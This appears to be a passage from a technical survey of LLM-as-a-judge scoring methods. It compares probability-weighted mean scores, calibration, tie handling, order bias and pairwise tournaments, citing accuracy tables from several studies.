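The third step is easy to overlook. Suppose a judge scores two answers from 1 to 5 and, when scoring answer A, assigns some probability to tokens that aren't scores, such as the first word of a comment.

| Answer | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | P(other tokens) | Sum without step 3 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 3.80 | 4.22 |
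| B | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0 | 3.95 | 3.95 |

The most likely score is 4 for both answers, but A has the higher mean. Without step 3, B would win, but only because the judge was more likely to start its rating of B with a number than its rating of A.

G-Eval, a 2023 method for scoring summaries and chatbot replies, was an early use of probability-weighted scores. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* follows its approach. Wang, Song and colleagues, who developed TrustJudge, say that G-Eval leaves out the third step.

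On a scale from 1 to 10, some models write 10 as two tokens, "1" and then "0". The probability that the first token is "1" therefore combines the probabilities of the worst and best scores. A scale from 1 to 9 avoids this problem.

### How accurate the mean is

Wang and colleagues compared the mean with the most likely score in 120 cases, which combined four judges, three judging formats, prompts with and without a written explanation, and five sets of test data. The mean was more accurate in 92 of them. The table shows the results for pointwise scores from 1 to 9 without an explanation, with half credit for ties.

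| Judge | RewardBench, most likely score | RewardBench, mean | MT-Bench, most likely score | MT-Bench, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 71.9% | 81.5% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 73.5% | 81.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 66.2% | 74.0% |

For the two judges with published tie rates, nearly all of the gain on RewardBench from using the mean score instead of the most likely score came from tied pairs. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs. Ties get half credit, so accuracy on those pairs was 50%, while the mean got 72% of them right. This accounts for 0.17 × 0.22, or 3.7 percentage points, of the 4.0-point gain. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives 0.35 × 0.19, or 6.7 of the 7.1 points. The two methods were about equally accurate on pairs where the most likely scores differed.

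Guessing would have been right only half the time, so these ties hid information about which answer was better. The mean may be less accurate when the candidates are closer in quality than the pairs in RewardBench.

The mean also makes a longer scale unnecessary. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 9-point scale with a 99-point one, the mean's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 88.0% to 86.7% for GPT-4o and stayed at 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

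Besides the mean, Wang and colleagues tried a risk-averse version, which lowers an answer's score if the judge gives substantial probability to scores below the mean. It was slightly more accurate than the mean on RewardBench, at 88.4% for GPT-4o and 79.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Another method picks the answer that would more often get the higher score if one score were drawn for each answer from the judge's probabilities. It reached 87.8% and 78.9%, respectively. The differences between these methods are small compared with the gain from using the probabilities at all.

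### TrustJudge

TrustJudge computes a mean on a 100-point scale and converts it back to the original 5-point scale. Wang, Song and colleagues designed it to reduce conflicts between a judge's scores and its pairwise verdicts. A conflict occurs when the judge scores one answer higher but doesn't pick it in a direct comparison, or scores both the same but picks one. The table shows how often conflicts occurred across 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard.

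| Judge | Most likely score, 1–5 | G-Eval's method | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 15.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 23.2% | 22.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from using probabilities, which G-Eval already did. TrustJudge's refinements removed at most another 1.6 percentage points of conflicts.

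The measure also overstates how much the judge has improved, because a tied score always conflicts with a verdict that picks a winner. Breaking ties by coin flip would remove about half of these conflicts without adding any information. A more direct test of accuracy compared each score with a human-verified one. TrustJudge's score was closer than the ordinary score 45% to 57% of the time, depending on the judge and scale, so its advantage there was small. That test measures distance from the right score, though, and a judge can order two answers correctly while scoring both too high.

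TrustJudge also uses probabilities to settle ties between pairwise verdicts. For each possible verdict, it adds up the probabilities from both orders:

| Order | A better | Tie | B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B shown first | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Sum | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

Requiring the same winner in both orders would give a tie here, but the sum favors A because the judge was more confident when it preferred A. Summing the probabilities raised the share of pairwise verdicts that matched the human-verified ones from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o and from 72.1% to 78.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. Ties counted as errors whenever the verified verdict named a winner, so breaking ties at random would also have produced some of this gain. Wang and colleagues found a similar benefit when ties received half credit, which removes the advantage of guessing. With Llama-3.1-8B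 as the judge, combining the probabilities before choosing a verdict raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

The finer scores may also improve training data. Wang, Song and colleagues trained two models with DPO, using preference pairs labeled by either ordinary 5-point scores or TrustJudge's scores. On AlpacaEval 2, the TrustJudge labels raised the win rate from 20.9% to 24.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 15.1% to 18.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. After adjustment for answer length, the gains were 1.4 and 1.7 points, small enough to be due to chance. The paper's text reports gains of 16.2 and 10.7 points over the 5-point labels, but those figures match the gains over the models before DPO.

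Unlike whole-number scores, mean scores rarely tie, so one answer nearly always ranks higher even when two are equally good. TrustJudge therefore has an optional tolerance, which works like the threshold in tie calibration. A developer choosing one answer can leave the tolerance at zero, while one building preference pairs may want to raise it and discard the near-ties.

### The probability of "yes" and signals inside the model

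Girrbach and colleagues compared the mean with two other fine-grained scores. The first is the probability the judge assigns to "yes" when asked whether an answer is good. The second comes from a probe, a small classifier that predicts quality from the judge's internal activations, the numbers the judge computes while processing the text.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give a version of the "yes" score that leaves out irrelevant tokens:

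score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

P(yes) includes every spelling of the word, such as "Yes" and "YES". If those tokens have a total probability of 0.72 and the tokens for "no" have 0.18, the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80. If only the judge's word were kept, all answers scoring above 0.5 would get "yes" and tie.

Girrbach and colleagues tested the methods on ten sets of answer pairs and broke ties in the ordinary score at random. The table shows average accuracy, with probes trained on pairs from the Tülu dataset.

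| Judge | Ordinary score, 1–10 | Mean score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | – |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

The mean was the best method for the two largest judges, but it failed badly for two others. Prometheus, a model trained for judging, didn't follow the instruction to reply with only a number or only "yes" or "no". Qwen3 14B's mean was less accurate than its ordinary score. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated probabilities, but the way the model splits numbers into tokens could also be responsible. If it writes 10 as two tokens, a score of 10 would be counted as a 1.

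Girrbach and colleagues found the same pattern in a test closer to best-of-n selection. They had the judges rank answers from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts and compared the rankings with GPT-5-Mini's. Using the mean instead of the ordinary score raised the rank correlation from 0.30 to 0.45 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.40 to 0.48 for Selene-1. For Qwen3 14B, the correlation fell from 0.40 to −0.15, so choosing by the mean would probably have been worse than choosing at random. A developer should therefore check the method on a few hundred labeled answers before relying on it.

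When a judge is asked whether an answer is good, its probability of "yes" tends to be close to 0 or 1. This alone doesn't harm selection, since an answer with 0.99 still ranks above one with 0.98. But two good answers can both get a confident "yes", and the difference between 0.99 and 0.98 may then mean little, because the judge wasn't asked how good each answer is.

Probes can recover information that a model's output doesn't show, but they need labeled examples and access to the model's internals. Their results were also uneven. With Phi-4, the probe did better than the mean on JudgeBench (88% vs. 69%) but worse on UltraFeedback (68% vs. 82%).

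Gulati and Wunder found similar strengths and limits when three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters judged solutions to mathematics problems. They simulated sending the lowest-scoring 5% of solutions to a human reviewer. In six tests, the probe caught between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the probability of "yes" did. But it became less accurate when they trained it on one set of problems and used it on another. They also ranked solutions to different problems together, so their results are only indirect evidence about choosing between answers to the same prompt.

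### Correcting for favorite numbers and combining judges

A judge's bias toward certain numbers also distorts its probabilities. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* uses its random-number test to correct for this. When the judge scores real answers, the method lowers the probabilities of numbers that came up more often than chance in the test and raises the probabilities of those that came up less often.

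The correction can even separate answers that tie on their most likely score. If a judge gives one answer a probability of 0.6 for a score of 8 and 0.4 for a 9, and gives another answer 0.6 for an 8 and 0.4 for a 7, halving the weight of 8 changes their most likely scores to 9 and 7.

In tests with five judges, the version that described the scoring task when asking for random numbers raised the average rank correlation with human scores from 0.34 to 0.38 for summaries and from 0.62 to 0.72 for sentence similarity. Most of the gain for sentence similarity came from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. HelpSteer2, which contains ratings of chatbot answers, is the closest of the four datasets to ordinary best-of-n selection. The correlation there hardly changed, rising from 0.130 to 0.138.

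In *JudgeMoE* (October 2026), Liu, James and colleagues compared most likely and mean scores across six small judges and several datasets. The mean correlated better with human labels in most of the valid tests. Each of the five scales they tried, from 1–3 to 1–100, gave the best result for at least one combination of judge and dataset.

They also trained models to combine the six judges' outputs, and varied how much of each judge's output the combining model could see.

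| Information from each judge | Average rank correlation with human labels |
|---|---|
| Most likely score | 0.263 |
| Mean score | 0.310 |
| Both scores | 0.367 |
| Both scores, plus summaries of the probabilities | 0.378 |

Seeing both the most likely score and the mean score was clearly better than seeing only the most likely one, but the further gain from seeing the full probabilities could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The mean scores therefore already give a developer much of the useful information.

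The full method, JudgeMoE, combines the judges' probabilities before computing a score. For each possible score, it takes a weighted geometric mean of the judges' probabilities, with weights that depend on the answer. This gives more influence to confident judges. Suppose one judge puts 0.02 on 3, 0.96 on 4 and 0.02 on 5, while another puts 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on the same scores. Their mean scores are 4.0 and 4.3, which average 4.15. With equal weights and no further adjustment, the geometric method gives about 4.05, closer to the nearly certain judge's 4.0.

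In the original ten tests, JudgeMoE had an average correlation of 0.383, compared with 0.304 for the same kind of combination with equal weights and 0.341 for the best single judge in each test. The lead over the best single judge wasn't statistically significant until Liu and colleagues added six more tests with the same JudgeMoE settings. Across all 16 tests, the average gain was 0.039. Combining judges has limited potential here because they often make the same mistakes. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.78.

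These correlations cover whole datasets, so they don't show how many ties between answers to the same prompt the method would break correctly.

### Written reasoning narrows the probabilities

The probability-weighted mean score helps less when the judge explains its score before giving it. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's score distribution on a 9-point scale had an average standard deviation of about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 with one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.8 and 0.5.

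Suppose a judge could take either a favorable or a critical view of an answer. If it has to give a score immediately, it might put probability 0.6 on a score of 9 and 0.4 on a 7, for a mean of 8.2. If it first writes a favorable explanation, almost all of the probability moves to 9, because a 7 would no longer fit the text. The judge was just as uncertain before it wrote the explanation, but that uncertainty was about which explanation to write, so the score probabilities no longer show it.

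Across the four judges, leaving out the explanation raised the mean's accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for the most likely score. Nearly all of the improvement came from the three small models. GPT-4o's mean improved by only 0.6 points, and its most likely score became 1.1 points less accurate. Landesberg also found that telling the judge to think step by step lowered its accuracy from 39% to 35%, but with 300 prompts this could be due to chance.

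The same narrowing may occur in today's reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If it does, the final score will have a probability close to 1, and the mean will tie almost as often as the most likely score. This is a prediction, because Wang and colleagues tested only short explanations from 2024 models.

The only reasoning model in the TrustJudge tests was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Its scores conflicted with its pairwise verdicts in 58.8% of pairs, and TrustJudge reduced this to 49.3%. The ordinary Llama-3.1-8B had far fewer conflicts, at 29.7% without TrustJudge and 23.8% with it. Wang, Song and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics made the reasoning model a worse judge. Results from one small model from early 2025 are weak evidence about the strongest reasoning judges of late 2026.

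A developer with a reasoning judge can turn the reasoning off, if the model allows it, and compute the mean score from the judge's probabilities, or let the judge reason several times and average the scores. Repeated runs can reveal uncertainty that a single explanation hides, because the judge may assess the answer differently each time.

### Scoring the same answer several times

Repeated scoring also works when the provider doesn't reveal the judge's probabilities. The average of many independent scores approaches the judge's mean score, but slowly. If a judge gives 7, 8 and 9 with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for answer A, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for answer B, the means are 8.1 and 7.9.

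| Scores per answer | Chance of a tie | Chance of picking A, with ties broken at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 58% |
| 5 | 16% | 67% |
| 25 | 5% | 84% |
| Mean from the probabilities | 0% | 100% |

Scoring each answer five times breaks more than half of the ties, but some of the new decisions are wrong. Reading the judge's probabilities from a single run would give the exact mean score with much less computation. Repeated scoring is therefore useful mainly when the probabilities are hidden or when the judge's written reasoning has concentrated them on fewer scores.

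Landesberg tested repeated scoring on 500 prompts with four answers each. Averaging five scores per answer, instead of using one, reduced the share of prompts with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29%, but raised top-1 accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Random tie-breaking already picked the best answer on many of these prompts, so removing a tie often didn't change the outcome. The 3-point gain is also uncertain, because it amounts to about 15 more correct picks and the starting figures for this sample are hard to reconcile with the main benchmark.

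Five scores for each of four answers take 20 judge calls per prompt instead of 4. Landesberg therefore simulated a cheaper, adaptive version using the stored scores:

1. Score each of the four answers once.
2. Stop if the best answer leads by at least 10 points out of 100.
3. Otherwise, score only the top two again, until one leads by that much or both have three scores.

| Method | Judge calls per prompt | Top-1 accuracy |
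|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 4.0 | 48.4% |
| Adaptive | 7.7 | 51.0% |
| Five scores per answer | 20.0 | 51.4% |

The adaptive version kept 87% of the gain with 23% of the extra judge calls. It saved calls mainly by rescoring only the top two answers and stopping at three scores each. Stopping earlier than that saved very little. Scoring the top two answers three times each and the other two once takes 8 calls, and the average was 7.7, so most prompts reached the limit. Rescoring only two answers could be a problem when three or four tie for first place, because the method then has to choose which two to rescore.

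Repeated scores also help identify prompts that would benefit from a better judge. On the same 500 prompts, Landesberg measured how much quality would rise if a perfect judge chose instead. The spread of an answer's repeated scores correlated at 0.26 with this potential gain, while the gap between the top two single scores had almost no correlation with it (0.01). That gap was zero on nearly every prompt, so it couldn't separate easy choices from hard ones.

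Asking the judge for a range that probably contains the right score worked equally well. Landesberg simulated sending a quarter of the prompts to the perfect judge. Choosing the prompts with the widest ranges achieved 26% of the possible improvement over choosing at random, while choosing those with the smallest gaps achieved 5%.

### Two meanings of calibration

Calibrating a judge can mean adjusting its scores or checking its confidence. Only the second has any bearing on separating tied answers.

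In the first sense, an evaluator converts the judge's scores to match the reference labels on average. If answers that the judge scores 80 have an average label of 0.65, every 80 becomes 0.65. This can correct a judge that is too generous, but two answers that both scored 80 remain tied. Gulati and Wunder point out that any conversion that keeps the scores in order selects the same answers.

Landesberg's results agree. In the main benchmark, an order-preserving conversion changed directional agreement from 66.3% to 66.5%. The change is possible because such a conversion can give neighboring scores the same value, which turns a few decided pairs into ties and removes them from the count. Across the five judges, conversion raised the overall correlation with the labels by about 23% but did not improve recovery.

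In the second sense, a judge is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. When it gives A a 70% chance of being better than B, A should be better about 70% of the time. A developer can use such a probability to break a tie by picking the answer more likely to be better, unless the probability is exactly 50%.

Landesberg compared two ways to get this probability on 490 pairs. In the first, the judge chose A or B, and Landesberg read the probabilities of the two tokens. In the second, the judge wrote the probability that A was better. Landesberg sorted the results into five ranges and compared the average probability in each with how often A was actually better.

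| Range | Token probability | A actually better | Written probability | A actually better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.03 | 31% | 0.17 | 12% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.31 | 57% | 0.29 | 41% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.50 | 38% | 0.43 | 53% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 36% | 0.69 | 46% |
| 0.8–1 | 0.98 | 61% | 0.88 | 76% |

The average error was 0.27 for the token probabilities and 0.12 for the written ones. The token probabilities were far too confident. When the token probability that A was better was 98%, A was better only 61% of the time. The written probabilities were more realistic but still unreliable in the middle of the range. When the judge wrote about 69%, A was better in fewer than half of the pairs.

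Better calibration doesn't guarantee better choices. If A is the better answer in half of all pairs, a judge that always gives 50% is perfectly calibrated but can't break any ties. An overconfident judge can still choose well if its probabilities fall on the right side of 50%. Similarly, a mean score can be useful even when the probabilities behind it are too extreme, because selection depends only on which answer has the higher mean.

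## Does comparing answers in pairs work better than scoring them one by one?

When a strong judge chooses between two answers, comparing them directly usually works better than scoring each one separately, mainly because a comparison rarely ends in a tie. The evidence is mixed for choosing the best of four or more answers. Comparisons also take more computation and have problems that separate scores don't, such as a judge preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

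### Choosing between two answers

Landesberg tested both methods on 7,000 pairs of answers to Chatbot Arena prompts. In the pairwise comparisons, GPT-5 could choose A, B or a tie, but the prompt allowed a tie only if the answers were "truly indistinguishable".

| Measure | Separate scores | Pairwise verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Tie rate | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Right when untied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Tie-adjusted agreement | 60.5% | 80.6% |
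| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement came from pairs with tied scores. The reference labels differed in 3,662 of those pairs, and the pairwise verdict was right on 78.5% of them, compared with 50% for a coin flip. This accounts for about 15 points of the 20-point rise in tie-adjusted agreement (3,662 × 0.285 / 7,000). Across the whole test, the verdicts were right on 66.3% of the pairs with the smallest differences in quality and 94.1% of those with the largest.

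The recovery figures appear to ignore the size of the quality gap between the answers in each pair. Both figures equal twice the tie-adjusted agreement, minus 100%, which is correct only if every pair has the same gap. The pairwise verdicts were more accurate on large gaps, so their true recovery was probably higher than 61.2%.

The test also included 500 easy control pairs, in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful. If both methods got all of these right, recovery on the other 6,500 pairs was about 15% for scores and 58% for comparisons. The easy pairs therefore raise the overall figures for both methods but don't explain the difference between them.

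A more serious doubt is whether the same model produced both the scores and the pairwise verdicts. The scores in Landesberg's main benchmark look more like GPT-4.1-nano's than GPT-5's. If the scores here also came from GPT-4.1-nano, the test compared a cheap model's scores with GPT-5's verdicts, and checked both against GPT-5's own ratings. Some of the improvement would then come from using a better judge.

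### Choosing among four answers

In a round robin, the judge compares every pair of answers, and the answer with the most wins is selected. Landesberg ran one on groups of four answers, which takes six comparisons per group, and also simulated using only four of the six. The table shows recovery.

| Judge | Prompts | Separate scores | Six comparisons | Four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
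| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Comparisons did worse than scores for both judges, and the full round robin used more than twice as many tokens.

Landesberg found evidence to the contrary in another test. For each of 3,741 prompts, Landesberg combined the available verdicts from the matched pairs and selected the answer that did best. Recovery was 51.3%, compared with 20.7% for separate scores. But the 7,000 pairs gave fewer than two comparisons per prompt on average, and only about one prompt had all six.

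The 51.3% is surprisingly high for so few comparisons. If quality is normally distributed, one error-free comparison between two randomly chosen answers out of four recovers only 55%, and this judge was wrong on about a fifth of pairs. The sampled pairs may have been unusually informative. Most of the variation in quality may also have come from a few bad answers, in which case avoiding them would be enough to produce this result.

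The GPT-5 results could differ between the two tests because the scores were weaker in the sparse test, where they recovered so little that almost any extra information would help. In the round robin, GPT-5's scores already recovered 79.8%, which left little room for improvement. If a weaker model produced the scores in the sparse test, GPT-5 may choose well in either format.

That doesn't explain the result for GPT-4.1-mini, whose scores left plenty of room for improvement. But either judge's deficit could be due to chance, because scaling up the uncertainty in Landesberg's main benchmark gives standard errors of roughly 8 points for 100 prompts and 13 for 40. GPT-4.1-mini's scores recovered 43.6% in the earlier 500-prompt test and only 26.2% here.

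The round robin may also have favored scores over pairwise comparisons, because GPT-5 produced the reference labels by scoring each answer separately. The six calls per prompt also covered each pair in only one order, so nothing corrected for a preference for the first or second answer.

### Small judges gain less from comparisons

Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner test because the same judges used both methods on the same pairs. They also tried a middle option, in which the judge sees both answers in one prompt but gives each a score. For each method, the table shows the higher of two accuracies, with and without a written explanation. All three methods use the judge's probabilities, so the separate scores are mean scores.

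| Judge and data | Separate scores | Both scored in one prompt | Pairwise verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 88.0% | 87.6% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 83.6% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 79.3% | 76.8% | 74.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 81.5% | 82.3% | 80.0% |
| Mistral-7B, RewardBench | 72.1% | 71.0% | 63.9% |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 74.0% | 80.4% | 73.5% |
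| Prometheus-2-7B, RewardBench | 75.2% | 70.8% | 69.7% |
| Prometheus-2-7B, MT-Bench | 81.6% | 80.9% | 75.4% |

Pairwise verdicts worked best for GPT-4o and worst for all three small judges. Wang and colleagues suggest that only a capable judge can benefit from seeing both answers. The small judges also depended on writing an explanation before giving a verdict. Without one, Prometheus's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, well below chance.

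GPT-4o's gain is also much smaller than the 20 points in Landesberg's test. On RewardBench, without explanations, its pairwise verdicts were 6.5 points more accurate than its most likely scores. Switching to mean scores, which break ties without any comparisons, gained 4 of those points.

### When the order of the answers decides

Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured order bias on 336 pairs of translations that human raters had judged equal. They showed each pair in both orders and made each judge model pick a winner. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the translation shown first 57% of the time and Qwen3-Next-80B picked it 46%, while two other models had almost no bias.

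The bias can be much larger. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) used GPT-5-mini to compare solutions to mathematics, chess and general-knowledge problems. When GPT-5.2 had written the solutions, the judge preferred the first one only 32% to 36% of the time.

The usual rule records a tie when the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers, so a judge with position bias brings back ties that pairwise comparison was meant to remove.

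Adding up the judge's probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict avoids most of these ties. In Wang and colleagues' test with three possible verdicts, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench and from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench. When its verdicts in the two orders disagreed, Llama usually favoured the better answer more strongly than it favoured the worse one. GPT-4o contradicted itself less, so it gained less. Its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 88.1% to 88.4% with explanations and from 89.3% to 90.3% without.

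### Verdicts that go round in a circle

Comparing answers in pairs may not produce a consistent ranking, because a judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Scoring each answer separately rules out such cycles, though some answers may tie.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often a judge's preferences form a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. They compared answers to AlpacaEval prompts from sets of three models, averaging the judge's preferences over both orders of showing each pair. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were circular on 4.0% of prompts when the three models clearly differed in strength, and on 8.5% when they were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21–23% whichever models it compared, close to the 25% expected if a coin flip decided each comparison.

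Order bias causes many of these contradictions. On MT-Bench, Wang and colleagues found contradictions in 23.4% of sets of three answers when Llama-3.1-8B chose a verdict for each order separately. Combining the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict reduced this to 4.0%. For GPT-4o, the figure fell from 2.6% to 0.7%.

Ties can also contradict each other. In TrustJudge, Wang, Song and colleagues count it as an inconsistency if A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C don't tie. Most of the inconsistencies they found were of this kind. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, their methods reduced the share of answer sets with any inconsistency from 15.2% to 4.4%. Part of that drop may not be a real improvement, because a sound judge can also produce this pattern of ties.

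Circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, make it harder to choose a winner. If a judge compares every pair among four answers and picks each winner at random, two or more answers tie for the most wins half the time. The developer then needs a tie-breaking rule again, even after running six comparisons.

Circular preferences, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, also affect leaderboards that compare every model with a single baseline. Xu and colleagues found no circles in the overall win rates of 20 models when the judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, but changing the baseline still changed the ranking. Comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model raised the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 82.1% to 86.3%. This means that about four more of the 190 pairs of models were in the same order as in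 the human ranking.

For large leaderboards, Xu and colleagues propose choosing each new model's opponents according to its results so far. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 then takes about 5 model-to-model comparisons instead of 19.

### How comparison can amplify a bias

A judge that favors confident or polished writing may favor it more when a plainer answer is next to it. Jeong, Park and colleagues tested this in *The Comparative Trap* (2024) on MT-Bench, which contains ordinary answers, and LLMBar-Adversarial, which contains 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks good but doesn't.

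| Judge | Adversarial, scores | Adversarial, pairs | MT-Bench, scores | MT-Bench, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Comparing answers in pairs worked better than scoring them one by one when the answers were ordinary, but worse when they were deceptive. Jeong and colleagues read the judge's explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described the weakness of the answer the judge then chose.

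The disadvantage on deceptive answers shrinks as judges improve, from 16 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo to only 2 points (about six of the 319 pairs) for GPT-4o. Today's strongest judges are more capable than GPT-4o.

The large advantage of pairwise comparison on MT-Bench is probably exaggerated. Jeong and colleagues used probability-weighted mean scores on the adversarial data but whole-number scores on MT-Bench, where ties would have hurt the scoring method. Wang and colleagues used mean scores and a stricter selection of MT-Bench pairs, and found that comparing gave GPT-4o an advantage of under 4 points instead of 17.

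Jeong and colleagues also tried combining the two methods in PREPAIR, where the judge writes an analysis of each answer on its own, then reads both analyses before comparing the answers. This raised accuracy on the adversarial pairs to 54.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 78.1% for GPT-4o-mini, about the same as when each model scored answers separately. On MT-Bench, PREPAIR changed accuracy by between −3.1 and +0.7 points relative to ordinary comparison. It requires only modest extra computation when there are many answers, because the developer can reuse each analysis in every comparison.

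### Should the judge be allowed to declare a tie?

A developer who has to pick one answer gains little from letting the judge declare a tie. Wang and colleagues compared prompts with two verdicts (A or B), three (adding a tie) and five (also adding "much better" for each side). The table shows accuracy after combining the probabilities from both answer orders, without explanations for GPT-4o and with them for Llama.

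| Possible verdicts | GPT-4o, RewardBench | GPT-4o, MT-Bench | Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.5% | 85.9% | 74.2% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 90.4% | 85.4% | 73.2% | 78.1% |
| 5 | 89.5% | 85.8% | 70.0% | 77.1% |

The number of possible verdicts hardly mattered for GPT-4o, but Llama did best with only two. However, every pair in these tests had a preferred answer, so a tie could never earn full credit.

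A tie option can reduce order bias when answers may be equally good. Dadkhahi and colleagues tested this on tied translations. When Gemini picked a winner, it chose the first translation 57% of the time without a tie option and 53% with one. For Qwen, the figures were 46% and 50%. With 336 pairs, chance could account for much of either change.

How often a judge declares a tie depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Gemini judged the same translations with three slightly different prompts and declared ties 12%, 21% and 38% of the time, so a tie doesn't mean the same thing under different prompts.

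Dadkhahi and colleagues correct for this by asking for several verdicts and adjusting them to a small set of labeled pairs. Half of the verdicts come from each order. The method counts the wins for A (a), the wins for B (b) and the ties, then calculates:

s = ½ × log((a + 1) / (b + 1))

A version of the Davidson model uses s and the number of ties to estimate the probability that the first answer is better, that the second is better, or that they tie. About 50 to 100 labeled pairs are enough to fit its parameters. The method declares a winner only if one answer's probability of being better is above 50%, and otherwise declares a tie.

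Suppose the judge gives 12 verdicts, with three ties each time. A simple majority vote picks A whether the other verdicts split 5–4 or 9–0. With illustrative parameters that make the weight of a tie equal to 1, the probability that A is better is:

- 5–4 split: 1.10 / (1.10 + 0.91 + 1) = 36%, so the method declares a tie
- 9–0 split: 3.16 / (3.16 + 0.32 + 1) = 71%, so the method picks A

With 12 verdicts from Gemini, the method matched the correct label on 56.6% of pairs from RewardBench 2's Factuality subset, compared with 42.4% for a majority vote. On the Math subset, the figures were 72.3% and 63.5%. For Chinese-to-English translation, the method agreed with the majority of the other human raters more often than seven of the eight individual raters did.

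These tests included pairs of equally good answers, so recognizing ties was part of the task. The method is less useful for picking a winner. If the parameter that multiplies s is positive, as it should be, the answer with more wins always has the higher probability, so the method differs from counting wins only in when it declares a tie. That could help a developer building preference pairs, who can discard the ties, but someone choosing between two answers could count the wins instead.

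### What a tournament costs

A round robin among n answers needs n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or n(n − 1) judge calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders. A knockout, in which the loser of each comparison drops out, needs only n − 1 comparisons. A Swiss tournament pairs answers with similar records in each round and eliminates none. The table shows how many judge calls each format needs when every comparison is run in both orders.

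| Method | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Knockout | 6 | 14 | 30 |
| Swiss | 8 | 24 | 64 |
| Round robin | 12 | 56 | 240 |

The actual difference in compute is larger, because the judge reads two answers in each comparison. A knockout also takes several rounds, whereas the judge can score all the answers separately at the same time.

Guan and Du's method runs a knockout in which five prompts decide each match by majority vote. Each prompt asks which solution is better on a particular aspect, such as logical soundness or factual accuracy. The judge sees the two solutions in both orders, and if a prompt gives different winners, a coin flip decides its vote. The table shows the share of problems solved when GPT-5.2 wrote eight solutions and GPT-5-mini judged them. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, HLE is Humanity's Last Exam,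 a set of difficult questions, and the chess task asks for a legal move.

| Selection method | AIME | HMMT | HLE | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 66.0% | 26.9% | 12.0% | 52.7% |
| Five aspects, approve or reject each solution | 78.0% | 36.6% | 12.7% | 62.0% |
| Knockout, one general question asked five times | 69.3% | 31.2% | 11.0% | 61.7% |
| Knockout, five aspects | 82.7% | 39.8% | 15.0% | 70.0% |

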